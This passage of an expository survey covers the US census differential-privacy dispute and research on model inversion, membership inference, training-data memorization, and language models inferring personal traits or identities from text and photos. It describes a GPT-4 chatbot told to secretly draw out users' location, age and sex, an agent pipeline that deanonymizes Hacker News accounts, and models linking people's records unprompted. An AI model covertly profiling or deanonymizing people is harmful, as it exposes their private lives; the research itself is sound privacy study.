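Bureau officials conceded in August that they would have to stop publishing some data. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026) reports that one official called small populations both the hardest to protect and the most harmed by disclosure avoidance. Abowd, who led the adoption of differential privacy, told NPR that most political mapmakers would probably find coarsened redistricting data unusable. The Association of Public Data Users says that even critics of the 2020 methods worry about losing local data.

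The first large product affected was the American Community Survey, a yearly survey that provides most local figures on subjects such as income, commuting and health insurance. On August 4, the Bureau said it could not give a release date for the 2025 one-year estimates while it looked for methods that complied with the order. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organizations, urged the Commerce Secretary to resolve the delay. The Bureau published the estimates on October 29. They cover only areas with at least 65,000 people, or 20,000 for a supplementary set, so they were an easier case than the five-year estimates, which include much smaller places. On December 4, the Bureau said it was working toward releasing the five-year estimates in January 2027.

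The change is also more gradual than the wording of the order suggests. The Bureau says it can keep using internal files that already contain noise, as long as it adds no more when making new tables from them. It expects the survey to comply fully by 2029. Data it has already published, including the 2020 census tables, will not change.

Opponents suspect that the order has little to do with accuracy. Dwork and colleagues trace it to the Center for Renewing America, which the White House budget director, Russell Vought, founded. The center had complained that even if the census asked about citizenship, differential privacy would make it "impossible to ascertain the status of individuals". Georgetown CCF infers that one aim of the ban is to help identify noncitizens. Bureau officials deny any political objective, and the center's complaint does not prove the Commerce Department's motives.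 But section 9 forbids the Bureau to publish anything that reveals an individual's answer about citizenship, so in this complaint the center was objecting to confidentiality that the law requires.

The order was still in force in early December 2026, but a new administration could revoke it before the 2030 census begins. The Bureau plans to release trial data for that census in mid-2027 and ask for public comment.

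## Telling what a model remembered from what it predicted, 2013 to 2026

The surname formula predicts a stranger's race from two clues, while machine-learning models can combine thousands. Like the critics of the census attack, researchers who tested these models found that a correct answer about a person doesn't show whether the answer depended on that person's own record.

### Traits predicted from Facebook likes

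In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) studied what 58,466 American volunteers had "liked" on Facebook, such as bands, brands and films. They recorded each volunteer as a row of ones and zeros, with a column for each of 55,814 possible Likes. They then condensed these columns into 100 or fewer and fitted formulas that predicted the volunteers' traits from them. To test a formula, they split the volunteers into ten groups and predicted each group's traits with a formula fitted to the other nine, so the link between Likes and traits used for each volunteer always came from other people.

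Given one gay man and one straight man, the model correctly identified which was which 88 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. On the same measure, it scored 95 percent for distinguishing Black from white Americans, 85 percent for Democrats from Republicans, and 60 percent for people whose parents had separated before the person turned 21 from people whose parents had not.

The model was less accurate about individuals than these scores suggest. Only 4.3 percent of the men were gay, going by the interests on their profiles, so calling every man straight would have been right 95.7 percent of the time. A model that scores 88 percent might flag 80 percent of gay men and 20 percent of straight men. Among 1,000 men like the volunteers, it would flag 34 of the 43 gay men and 191 of the 957 straight men, so only 15 percent of the men it flagged would be gay. That is more than three times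 their share of the whole group. Kosinski and colleagues warn that even an incorrect prediction could threaten someone's freedom or life.

Fewer than 5 percent of the gay users had liked explicitly gay groups, so the predictions relied on weaker but more popular clues, such as Likes for Britney Spears and *Desperate Housewives*. Liking curly fries was one of the best predictors of high intelligence. Users could hardly have known which Likes to hide, and Facebook made everyone's Likes public by default.

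### Running a medical formula backward

The drug warfarin prevents blood clots. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients, and a wrong one can lead to a stroke or uncontrolled bleeding. The dose a patient needs depends partly on which of three combinations of variants they have in a gene called VKORC1. Researchers have published formulas that predict the dose from a patient's genes, age, height, weight and other details.

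Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, used such a formula to infer patients' genes. Their attacker knows a patient's dose and background but not the patient's genes. The attacker tries each combination of variants in the formula, checks how well the predicted dose fits the real one, and gives more weight to common variants. The attack was right for up to 58 percent of patients, compared with 36 percent for always guessing the most common combination. For a second gene, CYP2C9, the attack did no better than guessing.

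The researchers had fitted the formula to 2,644 patients. When they tried the attack on 853 others, it was only 3 percentage points less accurate for VKORC1. Most of the 22-point improvement over guessing therefore came from a relationship between the gene and the dose that holds for patients in general.

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, objected to calling this a breach of privacy. By that standard, the formula would breach the privacy of people its makers had never heard of, which they compared to "spooky action at a distance". Much as Dwork had argued about useful statistics, they argued that no one can build an accurate model that prevents such inferences. They proposed measuring how much more a model reveals about the people in its training data than about everyone else.

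One attack tried to tell whether a particular record had been in a model's training data. On a model trained with Texas hospital records, it was right more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Revealing that someone is in a dataset can expose sensitive information, for instance if the dataset covers only patients with one disease.

Francis and Wagner (2024), in *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures*, caution that such tests usually assume half the candidates are in the data. In their example, an attack correctly flags every member and wrongly flags 5 percent of non-members. If half of 2,000 candidates are members, 95 percent of those it flags are members. If only 1 percent of the candidates are members, that figure drops to 17 percent.

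Francis and Wagner also applied Shokri and colleagues' principle to the warfarin study. They took the accuracy on patients outside the data as the baseline, called the 3 extra points for patients in the data negligible, and concluded that the attack revealed no vulnerability. They were right about the baseline, but "negligible" goes too far. The gap persisted when Fredrikson and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 different splits of the patients, so the formula did leak something about the people in the data. An average of 3 points can't show whether everyone was slightly exposed or a few unusual patients were badly exposed, just as an average in the census had hidden the people who differed from their neighbors.

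Fredrikson and colleagues also tried differential privacy. With ε at 1 or below, the gap between the two groups of patients disappeared, and the attack was only about 5 points better than guessing for either group. Differential privacy guarantees only the first result. The second probably came from noise heavy enough to obscure the medical relationship. In simulated clinical trials with ε at 5 or below, the noisy formulas increased the risk of death and other serious outcomes by up to 26 percent compared with giving everyone the same starting dose. With many more patients, the same ε would require relatively less noise, so the formula could become medically useful again, and the attacker could again infer the gene.

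### Taking away the model or taking away the record

*Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) compared attribute inference attacks with imputation, which predicts a missing value from other data. Each attacker knew part of a person's record and wanted one missing trait. The imputing attacker worked from a sample of similar records, while the others could also query a model trained on the person's full record.

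| How the attacker guesses | Gender, census data | Race, census data | Gender, hospital data | Ethnicity, hospital data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common value | 52% | 78% | 62% | 72% |
| Imputation | 59% | 82% | 66% | 72% |
| Best attack using the model | 64% | 83% | 68% | 74% |

The best attack combined imputation with the model's confidence in its own predictions, and scored only 1 to 5 points higher than imputation alone. Three other attacks mostly did worse than always guessing the most common value.

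An attacker may prefer a short list of confident guesses to an answer about everyone. Jayaraman and Evans therefore had each attacker pick the 100 hospital patients it judged most likely to be Hispanic, then counted how many were. They added an attacker who could inspect the model's internal workings and find the parts that responded most strongly to Hispanic patients.

| Records in the attacker's own sample | Imputation | Querying the model | Inspecting the model |
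|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

Inspecting the model doubles the share of correct guesses for an attacker who has only 50 similar records, but adds almost nothing for one who has 5,000. The gain comes mainly from what the model has learned about patients in general, so the attack also threatens people who were never in the training data. Jayaraman and Evans found that training with differential privacy didn't prevent this gain.

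The result depends on whether the comparison removes the model or one patient's record. A hospital deciding whether to publish a model needs to know how much the release would help an attacker, so it should be shown the attacker's success with and without the model, and here the model can help a lot. Comparing models trained with and without one patient's record is more useful to a patient deciding whether to contribute, and it shows that contributing adds very little risk for most of these attacks. Jayaraman and Evans point out that researchers often dismiss inferences about populations as harmless "science", and reply that they are harmless only if the attacker already knows the population well.

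### Two definitions of memorization

Researchers studying language models began by checking whether the models repeat their training data. Under the usual definition of extractable memorization, a model has memorized a passage if some prompt makes it produce the passage word for word. In the standard test, researchers give the model the opening of a training document and check whether its continuation matches the document exactly. The opening and the continuation are typically 50 tokens each, where a token is a word or a piece of a word.

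A model can pass this test by predicting well. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, proposed a definition that allows for this:

counterfactual memorization of x = average accuracy on x when x was in the training data − average accuracy on x when it was not

Suppose a model's training data includes three hospital notes. One gives Marta Lind's address as 48 Alder Court. Another records a breast cancer patient's sex as female. The third records the sex of one of the few men with the disease. For each note, the developer trains many models with it and many without it, shows them all the text before the address or sex, and counts how often each group gets the missing fact right.

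| Fact | Right when trained with the note | Right when trained without it | Counterfactual memorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta Lind's address | 90% | 0.0001% | 0.90 |
| The woman's sex | 99.5% | 99% | 0.005 |
| The man's sex | 60% | 1% | 0.59 |

The models nearly always give the woman's sex correctly, more often than they give Marta's address, but they hardly needed the woman's note to do so. They needed Marta's note to give her address, and they needed the man's note because general knowledge leads to the wrong answer about him.

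Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models on each of three collections of about two million documents, giving each model a random quarter of the collection. About 100 models had trained on any given document and 300 had not, so the researchers could use the same models to score every document in a collection. Training separate models for each document would have taken far too much computation. A press release in capital letters scored 0.65, a soup recipe 0.58, and a news story about a suspended student 0.28. Near-identical notices about stock options, which differed mainly in the company and the figures, scored about 0.04.

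A low score doesn't always mean a fact is safe. If ten web pages give Marta's address, removing one changes little, so each page scores close to zero even though the model has memorized the address from all ten. To find out whether the model depends on data about Marta, the developer would have to remove everything that mentions where she lives.

### What the early extractions proved

Researchers first demonstrated leaks with the simpler definition. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) recounts that in 2021 Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of memorized passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Larger models memorized more, and longer openings made memorized text easier to extract. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues made a commercial chatbot abandon its usual conversational style, after which it produced training text up to 150 times as often as in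 ordinary use. The text extracted from these models included people's contact details.

These results are good evidence of memorization, because nobody can work out a phone number from general knowledge. Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, make the same point about social security numbers and long passages of text. They warn that for other facts, a correct answer doesn't show whether the model remembered it, reasoned its way to it or guessed. For example, a model that correctly gives someone's nationality may have seen it in its training data or guessed it from their name.

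### Completing text that was not in the training data

By 2025 it was clear that a model can complete a passage word for word without having been trained on that passage. Liu and colleagues identified passages that a model could complete, removed them from its training data, and trained a new model from scratch on the rest. The new model could still complete some of the removed passages. The remaining data contained near-copies of some of these, but only short overlaps with others.

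Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, present a low-compute way to filter out text that is merely common. In their example, a model continues "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe". The sentence may have been in the training data, but "John Doe" is also a standard placeholder name. Their method divides the probability of a continuation after its own opening by its average probability after randomly chosen openings. A low ratio means that the model tends to produce the phrase after other openings too. For the largest LLaMA and OPT models they tested, between 55 and 90 percent of the sequences that counted as memorized under the older definition failed the new test.

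The method needs only one model and can separate memorized text from common phrases, but it can mistake inference for memorization. Suppose a training document contains a comment about a hook turn followed by the word "Melbourne". A model might give "Melbourne" a probability of 50 percent after the comment and 0.01 percent after random text. That ratio of 5,000 would count as strong evidence of memorization, although a model that had never seen the document could infer "Melbourne" from the comment. In a small experiment with 50 passages, Tiwari and colleagues found that the ratio was correlated with counterfactual memorization (0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the ratio is a useful approximation of that measure but not a substitute for it.

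Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, use a baseline closer to the one Francis and Wagner recommended. They compare how often a model reproduces its training text with how often it reproduces similar text that it can't have seen. They tested OLMo 2, a model whose training data is public, on 5,000 passages from Wikipedia articles dated before its training cutoff and 5,000 from articles dated 2024, after the cutoff. With continuations of ten tokens, the model reproduced 7.5 percent of the training passages and about 1.8 percent of the unseen ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization could have been prediction. With 50 tokens, it reproduced 0.74 percent of the training passages and almost none of the unseen ones.

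Some extraction methods fail this comparison completely. In one, researchers search for a short, odd-looking prompt that makes the model produce a chosen sentence, and treat success as proof of memorization. The method worked for Wayne Gretzky's well-known line about missing every shot you don't take. Cooper and colleagues showed that it worked just as well on a 2023 model for a remark the model could not have seen, made by the basketball player Jalen Brunson during the 2026 NBA Finals.

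The same kind of comparison can reveal memorization that ordinary tests miss. Cooper and colleagues measured how likely Llama 3.1 70B was to continue passages from *The Da Vinci Code*, and compared the results with those for a book that the same author published after the model's training. After they removed older quotations from the newer book, about 68 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* was in passages to which the model gave a higher probability than anything in the newer book. Only 12 percent was in passages that someone could expect to extract word for word within 100,000 attempts. Some other memorized passages were so improbable that extracting one would take many times the age of the universe, even at a thousand attempts a second. Results differ widely between books, and the model showed practically no memorization of one of the four they tested.

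Cooper and colleagues argue that extraction is good evidence of memorization once it exceeds a suitable baseline. They attribute the opposing view, that extraction is unreliable evidence, to Liu and colleagues among others, and argue that such work overlooked near-copies in the training data. Both sides agree that correct output alone is not enough to show memorization.

For private facts, how easily someone could guess the answer matters more than its length. A phone number is short, but a model has almost no chance of guessing one, so the baseline is close to zero. A person's sex or city may be a single token, and the baseline can be very high. When it is, a match is weak evidence that the model remembered the fact, unless the developer can compare models trained with and without the person's data.

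### Models memorize what they cannot work out

In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) reduced the computation needed for that comparison by splitting a set of records in half and training one model on each half. Whatever both models can predict must come from patterns the halves share. If one model is much better than the other at predicting a detail in its own half, it has probably memorized that detail.

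The researchers used this method to study fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller collection, such as a hospital's records or a company's job applications. In one experiment, the model learned to give an applicant's "portal number" from a file of invented hiring documents. Six details in the file determined the number, by a rule the documents never stated. The researchers then removed the file and asked the model for the number, giving it only the applicant's name and application ID, so it could answer only from memory.

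The model learned an easy rule within a few passes through the data and memorized almost none of the numbers. When the rule was too hard to learn, the model began to associate each number with a particular applicant. Ending training as soon as performance on new files stopped improving prevented much, but not all, of this memorization.

A low memorization score can therefore mean that a model has found a way to infer the fact. Anyone with a new applicant's file could use the model trained on the easy rule to get that applicant's number, which was never in the training data, so the number is no more secret than if the model had memorized it.

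### What deduplication and private training protect

Developers can reduce memorization by removing repeated passages from the training data, a step called deduplication. Xiong and colleagues report an experiment from 2022 in which models trained on the original data produced ten times as much memorized text as models trained on deduplicated data. Other researchers found that memorization rises faster than the number of copies, and that models seldom memorize rare passages.

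In their fine-tuning experiments, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that models were especially prone to memorize rare, unpredictable details that appeared among many ordinary examples. Personal information often fits that description. Deduplication detects repeated wording, so it may miss an address that appears in ten differently worded documents.

Differentially private training gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on finding the sensitive passages. At each step, the developer limits how far any one piece of training data can change the weights, then adds random noise to the combined change. Google DeepMind used this method from the start of training for VaultGemma, a model with a billion weights that it released in September 2025. VaultGemma's guarantee covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens in the training data, with an ε of 2 and a chance of about one in ten billion of exceeding that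 limit.

At an ε of 2, training on a sequence can make any answer at most about 7.4 times as likely as it would have been without it. Applied to the invented hospital notes, with each note in a single sequence, this gives very different results:

- Without the note, the model would give Marta's address one time in a million. With it, the limit is about seven times in a million.
- For the man with breast cancer, the chance of a correct answer can rise from 1 percent to at most 7.4 percent, instead of 60.
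- For the woman, the chance is about 99 percent either way, and the guarantee does nothing to lower it.

Google DeepMind also gave the finished model 50 tokens from training documents, compared its next 50 with the originals, and found no detectable memorization. But differential privacy made the model much weaker, and Google compared it to models trained without that protection about five years earlier. In the experiments by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, differential privacy also removed most of the improvement from fine-tuning. Their own method lost little of it and reduced memorization almost to the level of a model that had never trained on the records. The method trains two models on separate halves of the data and penalizes either one whenever it predicts a detail much better than the other does. It has no guarantee like differential privacy's, so the evidence that it reduces memorization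 comes from the attacks they tried.

VaultGemma's guarantee applies to single sequences, so it weakens when a person's information appears in several. If Marta's address appeared in ten sequences, the combined ε would be 20 and the limit on the factor would rise from 7.4 to about 485 million, which is too high to offer meaningful protection. Google says the model can generally provide a fact if many sequences contain information about it.

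The guarantee also doesn't cover inferences from general knowledge, such as the connection between hook turns and Melbourne. VaultGemma may be too small to use such clues well, but a more capable model with the same ε could infer where the forum user lives while remembering nothing about them.

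## Language models infer personal facts from text they are given, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, Staab and colleagues carried out the first systematic study of how well language models infer personal facts from ordinary writing. They took 520 randomly chosen Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016, and looked for eight facts about each writer: age, sex, location, birthplace, education, occupation, income and relationship status. The comments came from 381 forums where people were likely to reveal such facts.

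Two of the researchers read the profiles and wrote down whatever they could infer. They rated how sure they were of each fact and how hard it had been to infer, on a scale from 1 to 5. At level 1, the writer more or less states the fact. At level 3, slang might reveal that someone lives in Singapore. An example from level 5 is a writer whose mother used to push them around some ancient ruins, half of which are now in the British Museum. The answer is Athens. (Like the hook-turn comment, the published examples are invented.)

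Nine models then made three guesses at each fact from the same comments. GPT-4 was the most accurate, with a correct first guess 85.5 percent of the time and at least one correct guess among the three 95.2 percent of the time. The first guess was correct 51 percent of the time for the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 and 66 percent for the largest.

| Fact | Number scored | GPT-4's first guess right | Form of the answer |
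|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 97.8% | 2 options |
| Location | 232 | 86.2% | Free text |
| Relationship status | 165 | 91.5% | 4 options |
| Age | 120 | 78.3% | Within about five years |
| Education | 115 | 67.8% | 6 options |
| Occupation | 74 | 71.6% | Free text |
| Birthplace | 41 | 92.7% | Free text |
| Income | 40 | 62.5% | 5 options |

The two people needed 112 hours for this work, which would cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 took less than half an hour and cost about $20, making it roughly 240 times faster and 100 times cheaper. It did no better than the people, who could also search the web and see which forum each comment came from. But its low price matters because few people could afford to have investigators profile thousands of strangers.

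### Did the models remember the comments?

The comments had been public for years, so the models might have been trained on them. To check, the researchers gave the models the opening of each of the 720 comments that were at least 100 tokens long and tested whether they could complete the rest. They inspected every close match by hand, and all were text that appears in many places online, such as web addresses, two well-known jokes and a paragraph of law. They couldn't run this test on Anthropic's Claude models.

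The test detects only word-for-word memorization, so a model that had learned from another page that a user lives in Houston would pass it. But the prompts contained no usernames, so to use that fact the model would have had to recognize the writer from the comments alone. Memorization is therefore unlikely to explain many of the correct answers.

Some of the answers were plainly in the text, which is a more serious complication. About a quarter of the facts the researchers recorded were at level 1, the easiest level, and it takes little inference to tell that someone who mentions their master's degree has one. But GPT-4 did nearly as well on harder facts. For location, age, occupation, birthplace and income, it was right 85 percent of the time at level 1 and 78 to 84 percent of the time at levels 2 to 4.

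### Right according to whom?

The study's main weakness is that its "true" answers were the researchers' own inferences, which they did not check with the Reddit users. If a man writes about makeup, and both the researchers and GPT-4 take him for a woman, the study counts GPT-4's answer as correct. The researchers labeled about a quarter of the data twice, and the two labelers agreed on 222 of the 246 facts they were both fairly sure of. This shows that careful readers tend to draw the same conclusions, but not that the conclusions are true.

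The study also scored only facts that a person could infer with some confidence. Of 4,160 possible facts, eight for each of 520 people, the researchers were sure enough of 1,066, or about a quarter. GPT-4's 86 percent score for location therefore applies only to the 232 people whose location a human reader could work out, not to Reddit users in general.

The 85.5 percent figure also had no baseline. Suppose someone who hadn't read the comments could guess a writer's sex correctly 70 percent of the time, their age, education, income and relationship status half the time, and their location, birthplace and occupation one time in ten. These invented rates are probably generous, but they would give a score of only about 42 percent on the same 1,066 facts. GPT-4 was therefore getting a great deal of information from the comments. The evidence for this is strongest for location, where a blind guess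 is nearly always wrong, and weakest for sex, where it is right at least half the time.

Staab and colleagues ran another test that avoids both problems. They used Twitter accounts from a 2018 contest in guessing whether a writer is male or female. The organizers had supplied the answers, and half the accounts in the dataset belonged to women, so random guessing would be right about 50 percent of the time. GPT-4, with no special training for the task, was right for 90.2 percent of 1,900 accounts. The best contest entry, trained on 3,000 labeled accounts, had scored 82.2 percent on a different sample.

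For the other facts, members of the same group built SynthPAI, a dataset in which the truth is known (Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*, 2024). They invented 300 people and had language models play them in discussions modeled on Reddit, which produced 7,823 comments. A person's labels for the comments matched the invented facts 83 percent of the time. This suggests that the Reddit labels contain errors too, although the researchers had left out the ones they were least sure of.

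GPT-4 was the best of 18 models on SynthPAI, with 76 percent accuracy. This is about ten points lower than on Reddit, partly because real people sometimes state their age or city outright, while SynthPAI's invented users were told not to. The invented users also have fewer and much shorter posts than real Reddit users, as Du, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, which may make SynthPAI harder. But language models wrote the clues, which may make them easier for other language models to spot. The dataset also keeps only facts that the human labeler got right, so it can't show whether models find things that people miss.

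Someone who controls a chatbot can also make it draw out clues about a user in conversation. Staab and colleagues told GPT-4 to chat pleasantly while secretly trying to learn where the user lived, their age and their sex. In 224 conversations with simulated users, who had instructions not to reveal these facts, it was right 59 percent of the time. It got the user's sex right in 68 percent of cases, not far above the 50 percent expected from random guessing, and their location right in 60 percent, which is much harder to do by chance.

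### From traits to names

Statistical agencies would call a model's guess at someone's city or income inferential disclosure, or attribute disclosure if the guess is close to certain. The Reddit users remained pseudonymous. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can also work out who is behind an account, which is identity disclosure.

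The researchers began with 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. These users had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so the researchers knew who they were. They had a model summarize each user's posts and remove names, web addresses and usernames, but keep details such as employers and interests. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify each person, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person.

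The agent named 226 of the 338 correctly and 25 incorrectly. In nearly all the other cases it gave no answer. Recall, the share of all targets that the attacker identifies, was 67 percent, and precision, the share of the attacker's answers that are right, was 90 percent. An attacker can usually raise precision by answering only when very confident, but this lowers recall.

Lermen and colleagues also tested the agent on 33 of the 125 interviews with scientists about their use of AI that Anthropic had published with identifying details removed. The agent named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names to be right, though they could not be certain. Ko, Jeong and colleagues separately identified six scientists from the same collection in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026).

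In a larger experiment, Lermen and colleagues started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. A model first summarizes what each account reveals about its owner. A search then finds the accounts whose summaries are most similar to the target's profile. Next, a model compares these candidates with the target and picks one or none. Finally, it rates its confidence in the match so that the attacker can discard doubtful ones.

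| Method | Recall at 99 percent precision |
|---|---|
| Older method, without language models | 0.1% |
| Summaries and search only | 4.4% |
| All four stages, with brief reasoning | 36.0% |
| All four stages, with longer reasoning | 45.1% |

The jump from 0.1 to 45.1 percent makes the older method look worse than it is. Its inventors used it in 2008 to match anonymous Netflix ratings to public movie reviews, both of which consist of titles, scores and dates. Lermen and colleagues had to adapt it to lists of cities, employers and programming languages, for which it was not designed. The rise from 4.4 to 45.1 percent is more informative because both methods start from the same summaries. That improvement comes from having a model compare the candidates.

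### How much easier were the test profiles?

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their test profiles were probably easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. People who link to their LinkedIn page aren't trying to hide, so they may mention their employer or city more freely than someone who is. Removing the link afterwards leaves any such details in place.

Two other experiments avoided this problem by splitting each ordinary Reddit user's activity into two artificial accounts and trying to match them. When the only clues were opinions about movies, recall at 99 percent precision was 2.8 percent. At 90 percent precision, recall rose from 3 percent for users who had mentioned one movie in both halves to 48 percent for those who had mentioned at least ten. When the researchers used all kinds of comments and left a year's gap between the two halves, recall at 99 percent precision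 was about a third. The split accounts also gave the attacker an advantage, because two halves of one account are likely to be more alike than a person's main account and a secret one.

The researchers argue that easy profiles inflate recall but shouldn't affect how often a careful attacker names the wrong person. That is reasonable if the target is among the candidates, as every target was in the main tests, but a real attacker often won't know whether the target has an account.

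Precision then falls because false matches can outnumber real ones when real ones are rare, as Francis and Wagner explained about membership tests. In a made-up example, an attack finds 45 percent of the real matches and names a wrong account for 0.5 percent of all targets. With 10,000 targets, about 99 percent of its answers are right if every target has an account, but fewer than half are right if only 100 do.

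The attacker can respond by accepting only matches with higher confidence. Lermen and colleagues calculated that, on the Reddit accounts split by time, a simpler version of their method could still find about 9 percent of the real matches, with 90 percent of its proposed matches correct, even if only one target in 10,000 had a match. A person who writes a lot about an unusual life may therefore be identifiable even when most people aren't.

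It is less clear how much of this is inference. The models had probably trained on Hacker News and Reddit, though perhaps not on LinkedIn. Lermen and colleagues note that longer reasoning improved the results, which they take as evidence that memorization can't explain everything. That evidence is fairly weak, since reasoning could also help a model use what it has memorized. The agent that searched the web was combining inference with search. The person identified is equally exposed whether the model inferred, remembered or looked up who they were.

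### When nobody asks for a name

Ko and colleagues found that models sometimes link a person's records without being asked. They made pairs of small tables, one with identifying labels and one without, with exactly one person in both. They then asked the models for an ordinary analysis, such as whether customers who write more reviews also spend more. On average, Claude 4.5 pointed out the shared person in 77 percent of cases, OpenAI's o4-mini in 40 percent and GPT-5 in 13 percent.

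The tasks needed information from both tables, so a model would naturally look for overlaps. Still, the user might unintentionally learn which customer wrote an anonymous review.

The same researchers also tested agents on real data. In 2006 the internet company AOL had released its users' search histories with numbers in place of names. From 40 histories chosen because they were rich in clues, an agent identified ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public sources. Attaching a name to a search history also links that person to everything they looked up about illness, debt or family trouble, so identity disclosure leads to attribute disclosure. From 30 ChatGPT conversations, also with direct identifiers removed, the agent identified only one person, who belonged to a group of at most 12 possible users. Neither sample was random, so these figures don't show how common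 the risk is.

### Where a photograph was taken

Models can sometimes also infer where a photograph was taken. In *Where or Who?*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested current models on 4,536 photos from the sharing site Flickr. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash placed 24.3 percent within a kilometer of the right spot, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol placed 17.2 percent. Someone guessing without seeing the photo would almost never come that close.

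A specialized system called GeoRanker initially did better, scoring 32.7 percent. It compares each photo with a database of about four million others whose locations are known, but that database included some of the test photos. The researchers then tried two smaller databases of equal size. GeoRanker scored 25.1 percent when they removed the test photos and a random selection of others, and 12.1 percent when they removed every photo by the photographers in the test. About half of the 25.1 percent had therefore depended on other pictures by the same photographers, who might have photographed the same street with the same camera.

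GeoRanker worked partly by using a database to recognize whose photo it was, while Gemini and GPT-6.1 Sol used no such database and their scores did not drop. This resembles the difference between memorizing a fact and predicting it. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the usual rankings understate the risk from general-purpose models. However, Google and OpenAI don't publish their training data, so the test can't rule out that their models were trained on some of the Flickr photos.

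These results are more serious for a photo taken from a bedroom window, which may reveal where someone lives, than for a holiday photo, which reveals where they once stood. They also depend on how close a guess must be to count as a privacy failure. *VeilLens* (2026), a tool for protecting photos, counts any guess within 10 kilometers. By that standard, models fail to protect people far more often than they do at one kilometer.

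### Deleting the obvious clues

The simplest defense is to remove personal details from text before sharing it. Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments through a commercial anonymizer from Microsoft, set to delete places, names, organizations, dates, ages and numbers even when it was unsure. GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from 86 to 55 percent. Yukhymenko and colleagues found that GPT-4 could still infer about half of the locations in SynthPAI after the same treatment.

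The results for the five kinds of facts that the anonymizer should have removed show where it failed.

| How hard the fact was for people to infer | GPT-4 right, original text | GPT-4 right, anonymized text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 85.0% | 43.9% |
| 2 | 78.2% | 59.2% |
| 3 | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| 4 | 84.2% | 52.6% |
| 5 (hardest) | 69.2% | 61.5% |

The tool worked best on facts that people had stated outright. It was less effective against clues such as slang or a memory of some famous ruins, because they contain nothing that it detects as personal. Level 4 is an exception because inferring those facts often required looking up a name, such as that of a local event, and the tool deletes names. The bottom row covers only 13 facts, so the difference there is a single answer.

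Some researchers now judge anonymizers by whether a model can still infer the facts. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) tests how well a model can profile the writer before and after the text is changed. *InferPriv* (2026) applies a similar test to messages that an AI assistant sends on someone's behalf. The guesser sees only the message and has to name the private fact behind it. If the message asks for a lift to an appointment, for example, guessing that the person needs transport doesn't count, but guessing the medical reason would.

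### Asking people to rewrite their own words

Writers who know what they want to hide may still miss the clues that reveal it. In *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025), 240 people in the United States each read four short texts from SynthPAI and said which of eight facts a model could infer from each. They spotted the right fact 48 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for random answers. They were best at recognizing clues to location and worst with occupation.

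The researchers then told them which fact the model could infer and asked them to rewrite the text to hide it while keeping the meaning. Even with this help, only 28 percent of the rewrites worked. ChatGPT succeeded with 50 percent when given the same information. Rescriber, a tool that finds personal details and replaces them with placeholders, succeeded with 24 percent of the texts in which it found anything to change, and with 12 percent when it used more general words instead of placeholders. Rescriber is meant to catch explicit details, so this test was outside its purpose.

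One text described the ghost of an executed monarch in the ornate halls of the Residenz, a palace in Munich. ChatGPT changed the name to "a famous palace", but the model still inferred Munich. A participant instead wrote about a local ghost story spot where an executed man walks the halls, which prevented the inference because it also removed the monarch and the ornate decor. In another text, a taxi driver said that people respected him more for driving them around after he turned 30. A participant changed driving them around to giving people rides, which left the clue to his job intact.

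Most participants relied on this kind of rewording, and it was the least effective strategy. In a sample of 124 rewrites, paraphrasing worked 37 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for deleting something, 67 percent for making a detail more general and 71 percent for adding ambiguity, though only 14 rewrites added ambiguity. The researchers picked the sample to include similar numbers of successes and failures, so these percentages are useful for comparing the strategies but are much higher than the success rates in the full study.

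A model can sometimes guess a personal fact even when the text has no clue left to remove. Rescriber changed "my wife" to "a family member" in a comment about travel photos, and the model still guessed that the writer was married, on the grounds that people with families are often at an age when many are married. That guess relies mostly on how common marriage is. Rewriting cannot stop a model from assuming that someone is typical, so a test that counts every correct guess as a failure will underrate the rewrite.

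### Getting models to decline

The companies that run the models could have them refuse to profile people, but in 2023 the models rarely refused. Staab and colleagues found that OpenAI's and Meta's models refused none of the study's requests, Anthropic's refused 2.8 percent, and Google's refused 10.7 percent. Many of Google's refusals involved comments on sensitive subjects such as domestic violence, which may have triggered a different safety filter.

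More recent models will decline to link a person's records if told to protect privacy, but they then do worse on the task. Ko and colleagues repeated their experiment with that instruction added. The table shows how often the models linked the person's two records and how well they did on the task.

| Request and model | Records linked, without and with the instruction | Task score, without and with the instruction |
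|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis, GPT-5 | 13% → 0% | 87% → 77% |
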